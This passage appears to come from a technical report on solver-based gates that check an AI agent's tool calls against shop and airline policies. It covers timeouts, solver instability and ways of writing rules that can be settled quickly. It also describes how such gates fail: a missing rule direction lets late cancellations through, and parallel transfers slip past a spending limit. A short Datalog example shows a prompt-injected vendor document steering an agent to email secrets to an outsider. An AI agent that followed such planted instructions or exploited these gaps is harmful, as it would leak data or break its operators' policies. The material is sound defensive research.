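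For a gate, α determines how much a longer time limit can achieve. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 exceeds the refund budget's 800 ms, and the operator needs 1 in 20,000 because the agent's tasks have 200 checks. The limit has to grow as follows:

| Shape of the tail | Time limit for 1 timeout in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.15 seconds |
| Power law with α = 1 | 16 seconds |
| Power law with α = 0.5 | 320 seconds |

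With an exponential tail, the operator waits a little longer and the problem is gone. With α = 0.5, waiting is hopeless.

Gomes and colleagues tested 1990s solvers on hard puzzles, so their percentages don't carry over to refund rules. They also showed that restarting the search with new random choices can eliminate the heavy tail. Modern solvers restart routinely, but long tails persist. Shah and colleagues ran several current solvers on 4,086 queries from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. When the time limit rose from 10 to 60 seconds, the share of queries that cvc5 failed to solve fell from 9.5% to 4.7%. For Z3, in a mode that also writes out a proof, the share fell from 17.3% to 2.3%, so the shape of the tail depends on the solver as well as the formulas. Without proofs, Z3 solved nearly all the queries, but they came from projects whose developers had already verified them with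 Z3.

### The same formula in a different order

Small changes to the input affect ordinary solvers in much the same way as the random tie-breaking that Gomes and colleagues added, which ordinary solvers lack. Solvers often break ties by the order in which lines and names appear in the formula. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues explain in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) that a minor edit can therefore send the search down a different path, which may be exponentially longer or shorter.

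*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured how often changes that preserve a query's meaning affect whether the solver succeeds. The study took 17,043 queries from six program verification projects and tested each with three kinds of change: shuffling the lines, renaming the symbols and giving the solver a new random seed. It ran 60 variants for each kind of change, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. A query counted as unstable if the solver succeeded on more than about 5% but less than about 95% of the variants.

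With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of queries were unstable overall and 5.0% in the worst project. Shuffling revealed the most instability. In the worst project, shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable queries, compared with 3.9% for new seeds, so an engineer who tests a gate only by changing the seed will miss most of the instability. When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds for two projects, the share of unstable queries hardly changed.

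Solver upgrades could also make stable queries unstable. This happened to 285 queries between two versions of Z3 released about a year apart. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of these cases to two edits that together changed 31 lines of Z3's code. Both edits affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or".

A gate's queries routinely change in these ways, because each refund comes with different names and a different sequence of items. But the queries in *Mariposa* are a harsher test than a refund rule, because verification queries can run to thousands of lines and usually contain quantifiers, while a refund rule has a handful of lines and may have no quantifiers. One of the six projects used only a decidable fragment, and 0.52% of its queries were unstable, compared with 4.27% for comparable parts of an undecidable version of the same software. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two versions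 also differ in other ways. Quantified queries can also be stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the same test to projects written in Verus and found that 0 of 363 queries were unstable in one project and 5 of 1,472 in another.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) extended the measurements to other uses of solvers, with 60,000 shuffled variants and a limit of 20 minutes. For Z3, 29% of the hard queries from model checking (a search for reachable errors in a program) were unstable, compared with 8% of randomly chosen ones. A query counted as hard if Z3 or cvc5 had timed out on the original version. Among queries that finished, those with longer average times also varied more in proportion to their average. One query took nearly 16 minutes as written and almost no time in its fastest order.

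The results for symbolic execution, which asks whether a program can follow a given path, are more encouraging. Z3 averaged one second on a random selection of these queries, and none were unstable. On the same selection, cvc5 averaged 157 seconds, and 9% of the queries were unstable. A gate's designer should therefore compare solvers on the gate's own formulas before concluding that a rule is too hard.

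Amrollahi and colleagues link instability to the complexity of the problem, since solvers steer algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case. Cebeci and colleagues conjecture in their 2025 paper that most of the instability users meet is an engineering fault. They examined 11 unstable queries and found a fixable cause for each: bugs in Z3 for six, unsuitable settings for two, and wrong expectations about how Z3 treats quantifiers for three. For three of the queries, every variant had timed out at 60 seconds, and after the bug fixes Z3 solved them in less than one second. The sample was small and not chosen systematically, but it shows that a timeout can come from a bug in the solver rather than the difficulty of the rule. The two positions are compatible. No solver can be fast on all formulas, but engineers can tune one for the narrow family of formulas that a gate produces.

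*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examines how Z3 avoids creating instances forever. Z3 limits how long a chain of instances may grow, but the length it counted for a term depended on the order of the search, so the same term could fall within the limit or beyond it. The researchers corrected the counting in Z3 5.0 and tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 queries from *Mariposa*'s most unstable set. The number of unknowns fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts barely changed, falling from 1,813 to 1,779, about a third of the variants.

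Irrelevant context also makes run times harder to predict. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes 78% of the instability in existing query sets to it. A gate that sends its entire policy to the solver for every refund includes a lot of irrelevant context. Amrollahi and colleagues reduced the variation by sorting the lines and renaming the symbols in a standard way before solving. The spread in total run time shrank in every category they tested, though for some only slightly, and average speed stayed about the same. The extra step took less than 0.8% of the total time. A gate that builds its formulas from a fixed template can get much of this benefit without the extra step by always writing the lines in the same order.

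### Which answers go missing

With quantifiers, solvers usually find unsat more easily than sat. An example adapted from Cebeci and colleagues' 2026 paper shows why. Let `total(n)` be the amount the shop has paid out after *n* refunds:

```
for every n:  total(n + 1) > total(n)
total(0) ≥ 0
total(3) < 0
```

The instances of the first line for *n* = 0, 1 and 2 together imply that `total(3)` is greater than `total(0)`, which contradicts the last line. The solver can therefore return unsat without using the infinitely many other instances.

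If the last line is deleted, the formula is sat, since `total(n) = n` satisfies it. But the instance for 0 introduces `total(1)`, which leads to the instance for 1, which introduces `total(2)`, and so on. The solver never finds a contradiction, but however many instances it checks, it can't rule out a contradiction in the next. To return sat, it would have to describe a suitable function for all *n* and confirm that the function obeys the rule. Some solvers have methods for this, though Shah and colleagues note that program verification tools typically switch off the main method. Without it, the solver runs until it reaches a limit, and then returns unknown or times out.

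Logic accounts for part of the difference. For quantified formulas without built-in arithmetic, a systematic search will eventually find the contradiction in every unsat formula, but no procedure can confirm every sat one. When formulas combine quantifiers, integers and open functions such as `total`, even the guarantee for unsat is lost, though solvers still do better on unsat formulas than on sat ones.

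Formulas without quantifiers that multiply unknown integers have the opposite bias, with sat easier to establish than unsat. A solver can try pairs of values one after another and will eventually find a solution if one exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and the solver can establish unsat only by an argument that doesn't rely on trying every pair.

Which refund checks the solver leaves unanswered depends on both the logical fragment used and the question posed to the solver. The question matters because a gate that searches for a violation permits the action when the solver returns unsat, while one that searches for a way to comply permits it when the solver returns sat.

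| The gate searches for | Often unanswered with quantifiers | Often unanswered with products of open integers |
|---|---|---|
| A way to break the rules | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
| A way to comply | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |

These are tendencies, so a gate can't treat unknown as sat. The formula about refund 0 was unsat, and Z3 still returned unknown half the time. The published failure rates also come mostly from unsat queries, which tend to be easier. Every query in *Mariposa* had unsat as its expected answer, because verification tools check a property by searching for a violation, and unsat means that none exists. If an operator writes quantified rules and searches for violations in the same way, those rates describe the harmless refunds, and the harmful ones are likely to time out or return unknown more often.

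## What has been measured when a solver checks every action

Only a few researchers have used an SMT solver to check a working agent's actions before they run. They mostly measured whether the agent broke fewer rules and still finished its tasks. They published little about solving time and nothing about the slowest answers, so the closest evidence on timeouts comes from logic puzzles and optimisation problems.

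### Z3 on every airline tool call

Winston and colleagues tested their gate on the airline part of τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and each task ran four times.

For each tool, a person lists in advance which variables the check needs and which statement must hold, such as "cancellation allowed". When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o fills in the variables from the conversation, and then Z3 runs the check. Calls to tools without rules skip this check. If the check blocks a call, the agent receives an unsat core, which is a small set of rules and facts that contradict each other. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

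With the gate, invalid calls fell from about half to 29% of the agent's write calls (calls that change something, such as a booking), but the agent also made somewhat fewer correct write calls. The overall success rate rose only slightly, but results became more consistent. The chance of succeeding in all four trials was 26% lower than the chance of succeeding in one, compared with 40% lower without the gate.

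A figure of 29% seems high for a gate that blocks everything its rules forbid. The scoring may partly explain this, because it compares the agent's write calls with the ones each task expects. An agent that books the wrong flight without breaking a rule would count as making an invalid call. GPT-4o may also have extracted incorrect values, and the formulas may have been wrong. The researchers had already repaired some formulas after running them on the same benchmark, so a gate for a new policy might do worse at first.

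Getting the formulas right took four attempts. When a language model wrote the solver's input directly, the result was full of syntax errors and undefined symbols. Feeding Z3's error messages back to the model produced 50 to 60 valid lines that left out many rules. AWS's automated reasoning tool then produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a judge model. This was the version that permitted late cancellations, because it contained a rule of this form:

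```
booked within 24 hours  →  cancellation allowed
```

For a ticket booked last week, the left side is false, so the rule says nothing about the right side. The gate adds "cancellation allowed" to the formula and asks whether everything fits together. Z3 correctly returns sat, and the cancellation goes through. To block it, the policy also needs the opposite direction:

```
cancellation allowed  →  booked within 24 hours  OR  another permitted reason
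```

The researchers added such conditions by hand in their fourth attempt. An operator would not notice from the solver's timing that the line was missing, because both versions are easy to solve. A gate could finish every check in a few milliseconds and still allow every late cancellation.

Winston and colleagues don't report solver times or a rule for what happens when the solver returns "unknown". Their formulas were probably quick to solve, since the policy conditions are simple constants and most values are known by the time Z3 starts. The call to GPT-4o before each check probably took much longer.

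### Rules about the order of calls

Kamath and colleagues call their system Agent-C. It is the gate that permits a call if at least one way of continuing satisfies every rule. Operators write rules about the order of calls, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". For example, the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order becomes roughly this:

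```
for every time t:  if the agent opens an order at t,
    there is an earlier time s at which it identified the owner of that order
```

The researchers use incremental solving, which lets Z3 reuse work from earlier checks. They set a two-minute time limit for Z3.

If Z3 returns anything other than sat, Agent-C discards the call and the language model writes another. With an open model such as Qwen3, Agent-C can restart from the beginning of the tool call, but with a commercial model it has to send the whole prompt again. Each complete new candidate needs its own check, so five candidates in a row could take ten minutes if every check timed out.

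The main tests used τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed all the rules, and utility is the share it also completed:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without gate | Conformance with gate | Utility without gate | Utility with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
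| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without the gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of the retail tasks, but no model did so with the gate.

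The design should produce perfect conformance, since a call runs only after Z3 has found a way to satisfy the rules. Utility is better evidence about timeouts, because if Z3 had often failed to answer on harmless calls, the gate would have refused them and the agent would have completed fewer tasks. Utility rose in every row, so Z3 must have answered most of these calls within two minutes, though an occasional timeout would not show up in these figures.

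Automatic translation caused fewer problems here than it did for Winston and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of retail rules from the English policy, and an agent using Qwen3-8B got the same scores with them as with the handwritten rules. The rule language may have helped, because a rule that starts with "before" forbids every call that lacks the required earlier step. The translator therefore can't leave out the opposite direction of the rule.

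### What the task times reveal about the solver

Kamath and colleagues measured the average time per task with Qwen3-32B. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules when particular actions trigger them, and DynaGuard, a judge model:

| Safeguard | Ordinary tasks | Adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | 28 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s |
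| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s |

Agent-C added 147 seconds to an ordinary task and 22 seconds to an adversarial one. These times include text the model rewrote after a refusal, database lookups and any extra turns of conversation, so they do not show how long the solver alone took. The agent also completed about twice as many tasks with Agent-C as without it, and completing a task may take longer than failing early.

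Rewriting was probably a small part of the added time. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C discarded about 18 of the 359 tokens the model wrote per call. Without the ability to go back within a tool call, it discarded 257 of 600. An operator who uses a commercial model can therefore expect refusals to waste more tokens.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how common timeouts could have been. A check that times out takes 120 seconds. If timeouts had caused all of the extra 22 seconds on adversarial tasks, there would have been one timeout in every five or six tasks. For ordinary tasks, the same calculation gives 1.2 timeouts per task. The real numbers are probably much lower, but one timeout in every ten ordinary tasks would add only 12 seconds to the average, too little to detect in the table. These estimates aren't strict upper limits, because a safeguard can also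 shorten a task, as AgentSpec did with the adversarial ones.

### Agent-C's claim to a decision procedure

Kamath and colleagues write that they use "a sound decision procedure" to check their formulas. "Sound" means that the sat and unsat answers are correct, which is reasonable to assume of Z3. But a decision procedure also has to finish on every formula, and no program can do that for the language they define. The language allows quantifiers, operations that join, measure and search strings, and multiplication of natural numbers, the feature that made the extended refund rule undecidable.

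The safety guarantee does not depend on this claim, because Agent-C permits a call only after Z3 returns sat. The claim would add a guarantee that every harmless call gets through, but that fails whenever Z3 does not answer. Agent-C is also in the less favourable position when rules contain "for every", because it needs a sat to permit a refund.

How often this happens depends on the rules. Many of τ-bench's rules concern earlier calls, which are all known. For example, the agent must identify the customer before opening an order. Rules about later calls are riskier. Suppose a shop requires a log entry after every message, and a message to a supervisor after every log entry. Agent-C also requires every session to end. Once the agent has sent a message, it would have to alternate log entries and messages forever, so the rules can't all hold and the correct answer is unsat.

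A solver that works through individual instances of the rules will have trouble finding the contradiction. It adds a log entry after the message, then a message after the log entry, and so on. Any finite number of these steps fits into a long enough session, so the solver never reaches the contradiction. A person can find it by asking what the last message or log entry could be, but that argument isn't an instance of any rule. Z3 would probably run for the full two minutes each time the agent proposed a message.

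Measurements on other quantified formulas suggest that a long limit may not help much. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) tested solvers on formulas with quantifiers over arrays, which are lists of values much like Agent-C's sequence of calls. Z3 solved 141 formulas and cvc5 solved 321, each solver taking 0.8 seconds on average. The published averages imply a total of about 1,015 formulas, so Z3 solved 14% and cvc5 32%. Most of the rest ran until the 20-minute limit. A shop's rules are likely to be much easier than these formulas, so the success rates don't apply to them. But if a gate's formulas also split into those solved within a few seconds and those still unsolved after 20 minutes, raising the limit from ten seconds to two minutes would settle few more checks.

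Li and colleagues avoid quantifiers by checking only calls that the agent has already made or is proposing. "For every call" then becomes a finite list of comparisons with no unknown values. Their system can check a rule that requires a later step, such as a confirmation after a refund, only when the session ends. It flagged 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule and 8 of 80 harmless runs. One of the false alarms came from a translation error that made a rule too strict, the opposite of the airline error. The rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so the system flagged an agent for moving a single event.

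Z3 ran a separate query for each rule, but every value was already known, so it only had to evaluate the rules. Its average of 0.27 seconds per run is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take if it had to search for unknown values.

### Timeout rates from puzzles and optimisation problems

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Z3 ran out of time on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. A typical puzzle gives some rules for arranging people or events and asks which of several statements must be true. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each translated 230 questions into Z3 programs, 20 times per question, which gave 4,600 programs per model. Each program could run for up to 30 seconds. Two of GPT-4's programs and one of GPT-4o's timed out, a combined rate of about 1 in 3,000.

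This is encouraging for small sets of rules, because language models wrote the formulas, nobody tuned them for speed, and each program had to test several statements within its 30 seconds. But the puzzles involve only a few people or events, so they have far fewer combinations than an order with hundreds of items. The 4,600 runs are also weaker evidence than 4,600 separate puzzles would be, because the 20 programs for each question share its difficulty. Ni and colleagues do not report how many programs took longer than the 800 ms in the refund budget.

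Even if the rate carried over exactly, it would affect about 6% of tasks with 200 checks each, well above a target of 1%.

In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used SMT solvers to check whether a program written by a language model represents the same optimisation problem as a mathematical description. For a delivery company, for example, the solver might search for a delivery plan that the program allows and the description forbids. The plan is not fixed in advance, so the solver has to find the values rather than just evaluate given ones, mostly in linear arithmetic. Each check had a ten-second deadline, which included loading the input and writing out the evidence.

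The system reached a decision on 2,860 of 3,034 problems (94.3%), with a median time of 0.4 seconds. For 134 of the other 174, the solver had no usable program to check. That leaves 40 undecided problems out of 2,900 (1.4%), and some of those may have failed for reasons other than time, such as an unknown result.

In a second setting, the system chose a solver backend automatically for each problem. It decided nine more problems, but the median rose from 0.4 to 0.65 seconds. An operator who compared the two settings by their medians would have picked the one that left more problems undecided. Zhang and colleagues break down the results of the second setting by the number of constraints in the program:

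| Constraints | Problems | Decided within 10 s | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,508 | 100% | 0.55 s |
| 5–24 | 946 | 99.6% | 0.69 s |
| 25–99 | 345 | 99.4% | 0.89 s |
| 100–999 | 87 | 82.8% | 2.59 s |
| 1,000 or more | 14 | 28.6% | 10.01 s |

A refund rule with a few comparisons would fall in the top row, where all 1,508 checks succeeded. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 checks earlier, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate for such problems is below about 1 in 500. An order with hundreds of items could fall in the fourth row, where the solver left about one problem in six undecided.

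These results are less informative about a limit of 800 ms. Even the smallest problems took a median of 0.55 seconds, more than half of the shop's one-second budget. Much of that time probably went to fixed work, such as starting the solver and loading files, since a formula with four constraints rarely needs a long search. A gate that keeps its solver running could be much faster, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

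### The missing percentiles

The three agent studies leave out most of what an operator would need to set a time limit:

| Study | Values open to the solver | Time limit | Published solver time | Timeouts or unknowns counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues | Any that GPT-4o did not fill in | Not given | None | No |
| Kamath and colleagues | All later calls | 2 minutes | None | No |
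| Li and colleagues | None | Not given | Average of 0.27 s per run | No |

None of them reports the 95th or 99th percentile of the solver's time, and no newer study of a solver-based gate for agents appears to do so either. Such figures are not hard to collect. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) gives percentiles for simpler checks on agents, including a search of prompts for text patterns that finished within about 0.4 ms in 99% of 10,000 repetitions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) at least times the stages of its gate separately. Its fixed checks add less than 10 ms per task, and its judge model takes 1.2 seconds per call.

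Two gates that both average 0.27 seconds per check can time out at different rates. One might take 0.27 seconds for every check, while the other takes 0.21 seconds for 999 checks out of 1,000 and a minute for the remaining one. With a limit of 0.8 seconds, the first gate never times out, while the second does so on 1 check in 1,000.

A useful study would record the duration and answer of every solver call, the reason for each "unknown" result, and the size of the formula. It would also report ordinary and forbidden actions separately, because one kind may be much harder to check than the other. Researchers who have already run a gate on τ-bench could add most of this by logging a few more values.

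Existing benchmarks would still be too small to establish the low timeout rates that long tasks require. Kamath and colleagues ran 165 ordinary tasks three times per model. If each run had ten checks, that would make about 5,000 checks per model. If none timed out, that would show only that the timeout rate was below about 1 in 1,650. Showing that it was below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 checks without a timeout.

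A busy shop can collect 60,000 checks itself. With 10,000 conversations a day and an average of 1.4 write calls in each, this would take less than five days. The solver can work on copies of the calls during that time, so a slow answer doesn't delay any customer.

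## Writing rules that can be settled quickly, and proving the hard parts before deployment

No published measurement shows that a solver can answer 19,999 of 20,000 checks on an agent within 800 ms. An engineer can depend less on that rate by sending the solver fewer and easier formulas. Once the gate has looked up the right values, it can evaluate many rules without a solver. A solver can check much of the rest before the agent starts work, when no customer is waiting for a refund.

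### Looking up every known value

Finding a set of returned items whose prices add up to $312.47 was hard only because the gate did not have the list of returned items. If the gate reads that list from the database, it just has to add up the prices and compare the total with $312.47. Similarly, a rule that contains the product `returned × price` is in an undecidable fragment when both values are unknown, but once both are known, the product is a single multiplication.

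AWS's gateway works this way. In an AWS example, an agent calls a refund tool for order 12345 with an amount of 450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a login token, the action from the tool's name and the amount from the arguments. Cedar then checks that the username is "refund-agent" and that 450 is below 500.

The shop's refund rule is harder to fit into this gateway. According to AWS, an ordinary policy can read only the user's login details and the tool's input, which doesn't include the price the customer paid. Adding a `paid` argument to the tool would make the rule easy to write but worthless, because the model would fill in the price. The shop can instead compare the refund with the price paid in the refund tool's own code. It can also write a rule that reads the result of an earlier order lookup. AWS has supported such rules since August 2026.

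If a lookup fails, the gate should stop and treat the check as unanswered. The solver returned sat for the $5,000 refund on a water bottle because the missing price was passed to it as an open variable.

### Limiting what stays open

Some values have to remain variables in the formula, such as the agent's later calls, or the refund amount when a check covers all possible refunds. The engineer can still keep the formula in a fragment of logic that solvers usually handle quickly, though each restriction limits the rules that the policy can express.

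A condition that begins "for every item on the order" needs a quantifier only if the number of items has no limit. With a limit of 40, the gate can write the condition out 40 times. A condition on every pair of items takes 780 copies, which is still a small formula. The policy then doesn't cover orders of more than 40 items, so the shop has to send those to a person.

Products of two open numbers become manageable if one of the numbers has a small range. The gate can then replace the product with a list of cases:

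```
    (returned = 0  AND  amount ≤ 0)
OR  (returned = 1  AND  amount ≤ price)
OR  (returned = 2  AND  amount ≤ 2 × price)
```

Each case multiplies `price` by a constant, so the formula is linear even if the price has no upper limit. A cap of 100 returned bottles gives 101 cases. Splitting the formula into these cases is a better use of the cap than keeping the product and relying on the number of combinations of quantity and price being finite, at 100 million.

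Fixed-width integers also guarantee that a search ends, but large products can wrap around to small numbers. Whole cents are the simplest choice for money. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and AWS's *Limitations* gives a maximum of four decimal places for fractional values.

For strings, ordinary code can sort the possible values into a few categories before the check. The shop's gate could label each payment method `original`, `own_gift_card` or `other`, so the solver would have three cases to consider instead of every possible identifier. This would also remove the error in the benchmark's formula, which accepted any identifier containing "gift_card". But a proof about the labels does not cover the code that assigns them, so that code has to be correct too. Cedar restricts strings less, leaving out regular expressions and offering only a `*` wildcard. If a rule has to list exact strings,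 a list of permitted values is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the gate refuses unexpected spellings.

| Restriction | What it replaces | What the policy can no longer express |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | "For every item" | Conditions on orders longer than the list |
| One factor split into cases | Product of two open integers | Larger quantities |
| Fixed-width integers | Integers of any size | Amounts beyond the width |
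| Categories | Arbitrary strings | Differences within a category |
| Stored flag | Search through earlier calls | Anything about those calls that the gate did not store |

### A flag in place of a search through history

Agent-C, the gate that searches for a compliant way to continue, expresses "authenticate before reading an order" with two quantifiers over time. A gate can enforce the same rule by remembering whom the agent has identified:

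```
session starts:            identified = {}
identify(c) succeeds:      add c to identified
open_order(o) proposed:    permit only if owner(o) ∈ identified
```

When the agent proposes to open an order, the gate looks up the order's owner and checks whether that customer is in the set. The delay hardly depends on how many calls came before.

An engineer can show one step at a time that the set and the original rule always agree. At the start, no call has identified anyone and the set is empty. When a call identifies a customer, that customer joins the set, and from then on it is true that an earlier call identified them. No other call changes the set or who has been identified. A solver can check each step before deployment, and the formulas stay the same size however long the sessions get.

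The set doesn't record when the identification happened, so a rule that the identification must be less than ten minutes old needs a stored time. A limit of three refunds per session needs a counter, and a limit on their total value needs a running sum. These rules are still quick to evaluate, but the engineer has to decide in advance what to store.

When the gate updates its memory also matters, because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 limit issues three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gate refuses it. Adding up requests has a smaller drawback,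 since the total can include a transfer that later fails.

For authentication the safe choice is the opposite, and the set must grow only after the identification has succeeded. Otherwise the agent could open an order while the identity check is still running. The system should therefore update counters that restrict the agent as early as possible and flags that unlock something as late as possible.

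### Languages that are quick to evaluate

Cedar, CEL and Datalog each build some of these restrictions into the language, so an author can't accidentally write a rule that never finishes evaluating.

A Cedar policy consists of rules that permit or forbid certain requests. A request goes ahead if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Developers report typical decision times below 1 ms, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. Because Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, a policy translates into one finite formula, and its designers chose the other features so that questions about policies stay decidable. However, Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can cap one refund at $500 but can't cap a customer's refunds for the week unless the application supplies the running total.

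Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is for conditions inside a larger application, such as authorisation rules for requests. According to its own site, CEL evaluates expressions in nanoseconds to microseconds. The application validates an expression once and then evaluates it at every request. The language can't express arbitrary programs, and an expression can read only the data the application passes to it. But applications can add their own functions, and a slow function would slow the check.

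Datalog, a language from database research, can follow chains of influence. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it to stop an agent from leaking secrets. In words, their rules look like this:

```
tainted(e)  if  e is untrusted input
tainted(e)  if  e depends on f  AND  tainted(f)
deny(a)     if  a sends data outside  AND  tainted(a)  AND  has_secret(a)
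```

The label `has_secret` spreads from sensitive files just as `tainted` spreads from untrusted text. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing hidden instructions, reads an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both the document and the file, so the gate blocks it. A rule about the email tool alone could not distinguish this email from a harmless one.

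To evaluate such a policy, the gate applies the rules to the recorded facts until no new facts result. The rules only attach labels to existing events, so 500 events can yield at most 500 `tainted` facts, and the process must end. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, this gate stopped attacks about as well as an existing defence that tracks information flow, and the agents completed substantially more of their tasks.

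The guarantee is weaker in practice because policies can call outside functions, including machine-learning classifiers, and Datalog does not limit how long those take. Datalog also treats any fact missing from the database as false. A rule that requires approval therefore blocks the action if the approval record is missing, but a rule that blocks emails when a document is labeled untrusted lets the email through if the label is missing.

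A language can also be quick to evaluate but hard to analyse. For example, no procedure can determine, for every pair of recursive Datalog policies, whether they always lead to the same decisions. A team that wants a solver to compare each new version of its policy with the old one has a reason to prefer Cedar wherever Cedar can express the rule.

### Solving when the policy changes

An operator can have a language model draft a Cedar policy for AWS's gateway from an English description. AWS checks the draft against the types of the tools' inputs, then translates it into a formula and looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. One example rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". At run time this rule would never apply, and the shop would have to work out the reason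 from complaints.

Some errors appear only when several rules are analyzed together. For example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since forbid overrides permit, the first rule has no effect. When the analysis finds such a conflict, AWS rejects the change and describes the problem.

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request *r* that only the new version permits:

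```
new(r)  AND  NOT old(r)
```

AWS illustrates this with a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. The edited policy permits more, although it looks stricter because it is longer. An order for 73 limited-edition units satisfies the formula.

Google's verifier for CEL, which uses Z3, performs similar comparisons. Its main example is a rule that opens ports 80 and 443 in production. An AI agent shortens the rule and drops a pair of parentheses, which opens port 443 everywhere. The verifier returns a request from outside production as a counterexample. If a suspected violation depends on a custom function that the verifier has no model for, it returns Inconclusive. To keep Z3 from searching endlessly, the verifier limits how deeply it examines nested data. Engineers can adjust this limit, and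 they need to know what a Verified result means for data nested beyond it.

Cloud permissions are the large-scale precedent for proving the hard parts before deployment. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) names two AWS products that use automated reasoning: IAM Access Analyzer, which determines who can reach a resource, and S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Their underlying engine, Zelkova, translates access policies into SMT formulas. Whether any outsider could read a bucket depends on the policy, so the solver can check this once instead of at every download.

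NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs each agent in a sandbox, likewise formally verifies the policy and enforces it outside the agent's process. According to Red Hat, the enforcement runs on Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine.

If the solver gives no answer at this stage, an engineer has to wait or simplify the rule. Meanwhile, the gate can keep enforcing the old policy, and every refund still gets an answer by evaluation. The time limit can also be far longer. A very heavy tail of run times might require a limit of 320 seconds, which is acceptable for an edit to the refund policy but far too long for a waiting customer.

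### Solving after the request but before the first action

He and colleagues run the solver during the conversation, after the customer asks for something but before the agent calls any tool. The agent's model first writes a plan made up of states and the conditions for moving between them. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, compute how long ago the customer booked, and then either cancel or decline. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules.

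One example plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown. To find the mistake, the system adds a log for each kind of call that the rules mention. The rule requires every entry in the cancellation log to have an earlier, successful entry for the same reservation in the log of flown checks. On the path that cancels, the log of flown checks is empty, so Dafny rejects the plan. The system also rejects plans that contain loops, so every path has a known number of steps and the logs cannot grow without limit.

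Dafny, the verifier, gets 10 seconds per state. When a plan fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. Reusable sub-plans for standard procedures, such as a refund, make this easier. The larger plan relies only on what a sub-plan requires and guarantees, so the verifier doesn't have to re-examine the sub-plan's inner steps. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning attempts ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

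The customer waits while this happens. Median planning time per conversation turn was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and the 99th percentile was 4.7 to 8.0 seconds. These figures do not separate the solver's time from the language model's.

If no plan passes every check, the agent continues with the best partly verified one. Before each action, a monitor checks the actual call against the rules without a solver. It keeps an index of which rules concern which tools, so it needs to check only a few rules for most calls. If the solver times out, the agent therefore loses some guidance, but the monitor can still block a call that breaks a rule.

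In tests on airline tasks, nearly all the protection came from the monitor. He and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
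| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone removed three violations per model and hardly changed how many tasks succeeded. The agent could still depart from a verified plan, so a proof about the plan did not guarantee how the agent would behave. The table doesn't include the monitor without verification, so it can't show how much the solver contributes once the monitor is in place.

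### Rules about sequences of calls

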